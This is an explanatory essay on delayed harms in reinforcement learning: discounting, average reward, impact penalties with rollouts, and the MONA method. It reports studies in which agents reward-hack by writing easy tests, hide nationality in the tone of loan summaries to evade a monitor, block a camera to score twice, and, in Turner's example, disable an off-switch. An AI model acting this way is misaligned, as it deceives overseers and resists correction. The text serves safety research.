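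A reward given at the end of an answer can still account for later harm if the person giving it looks ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that human feedback often contains foresight. When a rater marks an answer down because they expect it to mislead the user next month, the score includes a forecast. Automated tests usually contain no such forecast. If a coding agent receives a reward of 1 for a change that passes the tests but makes every later change to the program a little harder, the reward doesn't reflect that added difficulty.

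Agents that work on one task for hours raise the same problem on a larger scale. A longer task brings more consequences inside the episode, but the reward still leaves out those that come after the agent hands in its work. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that longer tasks make oversight harder, because they give an agent more chances to tamper with the tools that evaluate it and to reach unfamiliar situations. Outsiders can have difficulty checking how developers handle this. Even the research paper by Farquhar and colleagues omits some details of how they trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, because the procedure is proprietary.

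### Average reward and limits on totals

A robot that maximises its average reward per step should recycle a battery that would otherwise leak forever, however long the leak takes to start. But a harm that eventually stops has no effect on an average over endless steps. If the battery leaks for only 1,000 steps, leaving it by the pond brings a gain of 1 and a harm of 20, but neither changes the average, so the robot has no reason to prefer leaving it or recycling it. The average reflects temporary leaks only if the choice keeps coming up. If one battery wears out every 1,000 steps, leaving them all by the pond changes the average by (1 − 20)/1,000 = −0.019 per step.

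Naik and colleagues argue that average reward is also practical for training because its gradient has a simple form, though they list many open problems. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) still finds only a few methods that combine this objective with deep neural networks, and proposes a new one.

Many engineers instead keep discounting and raise γ towards 1. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), this works best when the best action is clearly better than the others, and can fail over long planning horizons because the differences in value between actions become very small. In the temporary leak example, with γ at 0.9999, a robot that delivers a parcel every fifteen steps has a return of about 6,700, and recycling the battery instead of leaving it adds about 18. An error of 0.3% in the estimated values could hide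 that difference.

A designer can limit the total harm without discounting it, even if the robot still discounts its task reward. But she has to decide when to stop counting. Suppose she allows 5 units of harm in each 1,000-step episode. The robot can stay within the limit by leaving one battery with 250 steps to go, or ten batteries with 25 steps to go. All ten keep leaking after the count stops. The limit therefore encourages the robot to leave batteries near the end of the episode, unless the total also includes the harm they cause afterwards.

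### Charging for the harm in advance

An immediate penalty, which worked for the drain cover, also works here. If the designer subtracts 20 when the robot leaves the battery and removes the later penalties, leaving the battery has a return of −19 for any γ, even on the last step of an episode.

But once the robot has received the penalty, it has no reason to prevent the harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Likewise, the robot has already lost 20 and gains nothing by going back for the battery.

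A refund for the harm that the robot prevents would restore its incentive to retrieve the battery. If it retrieves the battery after ten steps, it has caused 0.2 of harm and could get 19.8 back. With γ at 0.99, that refund is worth 17.9 at the time the robot leaves the battery. Even with the initial gain of 1, leaving the battery and coming back for it loses 1.1 overall, so the robot can't profit by repeating this. The designer must give the refund only for removing the battery, not for the passing of time, or the refunds would cancel the charge, as they do in potential-based shaping.

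### Predicting side effects with rollouts

An up-front penalty covers only the harms that a designer has foreseen, so some researchers have tried to penalise side effects without listing them all. They compare the world after the agent's action with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a comparison over one step misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact after one step, so the comparison shows no breakage. By the time the vase falls off the end, the new comparison starts with it already on the belt, so it breaks whether or not the agent acts on that step.

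*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which the error is large. Turner's method penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals. In the example, someone will switch the agent off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. The only other goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch immediately keeps that goal achievable, but so does waiting one step, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. Comparing disabling the switch with waiting one step therefore gives a penalty of only 1. The difference between staying on forever and being switched off is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Turner used a γ of 0.996, which makes the difference 250.

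The remedy is a rollout, a simulation of the future. A model of the environment predicts what happens if the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, and what happens if it does nothing from the start. The agent is still on in the first future and off in the second, so the penalty is large. Turner tested this in small grid worlds with a perfect model and rollouts up to the ninth step. The agent with rollouts left the switch alone. The agent without rollouts did so only when the penalty was so heavy that it failed to reach its goal in every test world.

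The exact length of the rollout made little difference in these tests, as long as it was long enough to show the relevant effects. That is reassuring when shutdown comes after two steps, but a nine-step rollout would miss a battery leak that starts after 1,500. Turner's version also compares the two futures at a single moment, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can miss effects that appear later. They compare the futures at every step instead, but give step k a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. With γ at 0.99, everything after the first 1,500 steps has a total weight of about three ten-millionths, so the penalty itself discounts delayed harms.

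Longer rollouts also need a model that stays accurate for longer, and the assumption that the agent does nothing afterwards becomes less realistic. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that jumps but, in the simulation, can't prepare for its landing. It recommends developing rollouts in which the agent keeps acting, perhaps under its current policy. The penalty could then also account for the agent closing a door it had opened.

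### The case for a short horizon

All these remedies are meant to extend the agent's objective further into the future, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that a short horizon can be safer. They worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. An agent that gains from rewards many steps away may learn a long plan whose individual steps look harmless, and people may not recognise the plan as harmful even after seeing it.

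Their method, MONA, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximises only the reward for its present action, as if γ were 0. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, adds a score for how useful the action seems likely to be later:

reward = immediate reward + approval.

Without the overseer's approval, MONA's objective would include none of the harm from the leaking battery. But an overseer who expects the leak can subtract 20 from the approval immediately. MONA can therefore handle slow harms through the same kind of up-front penalty, with the overseer forecasting the harm.

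In one of the three settings used to test MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the tests partly for making the later code score well, and the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its training score rose while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score but wrote better code.

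In another setting, a model summarised loan applications and then used the summaries to decide on them. The researchers rigged the data so that using the applicant's nationality would improve the model's score, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary model learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its decisions changed. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

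The last setting was a grid world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original team's published data for a neural-network agent:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
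|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The ideal approval in this comparison came from the values of a policy that already did the right thing. Heath also tried approval from trained classifiers, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The short training may be the only reason for the low success rate, and it also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

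Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step agent can find the best policy for the full task if the approval it receives accurately reflects the value of what follows under that policy. A short horizon therefore doesn't reduce performance when the overseer's forecasts are perfect. Real forecasts are imperfect, so the agent will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. They also acknowledge that MONA can't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the reward within a single step. In January 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of that time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

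For slow harms, the most important restriction is that approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for loan summaries on the decisions of a frozen model, the agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Long rollouts can create the same problem if their simulated results feed back into the reward. Such rollouts help an agent learn about delayed harm, but they also let it learn which actions make the simulated results look good.

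The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the overseer is more likely to miss a harm or the agent is more likely to manipulate later rewards. If later penalties record a harm that the overseer failed to predict, an agent with a long horizon can learn from them, unlike a MONA agent. If the later rewards are easy to manipulate, a long horizon gives the agent a reason to manipulate them. The designer already knows about the battery leak and has quantified it, so she can penalise the agent for it in advance and keep the horizon short. When nobody has predicted a leak, a long horizon helps only if the reward depends on the pond's condition and training lasts long enough for the damage to appear.

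### Experiments that change the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent in the camera world was more likely to cheat when it planned more steps ahead. With perfect approval, the one-step agent did the task properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With inaccurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any blocking.

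Turner varied γ in a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. Results were best with γ at about 0.996. When γ was lower, the penalty was too sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings and discouraged it from moving. When γ was closer to 1, learning the values of the other goals took too much data. But γ also affected how the side-effect penalty was calculated, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discounting a harm.

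Li and colleagues also varied γ, but they measured task success, not harm. A more direct test would be to train robots on a task like the leaking battery, using several discount factors and episode lengths, with and without value estimates where each episode is cut off. Researchers would then run each simulation far beyond the training limit and add up the undiscounted harm.
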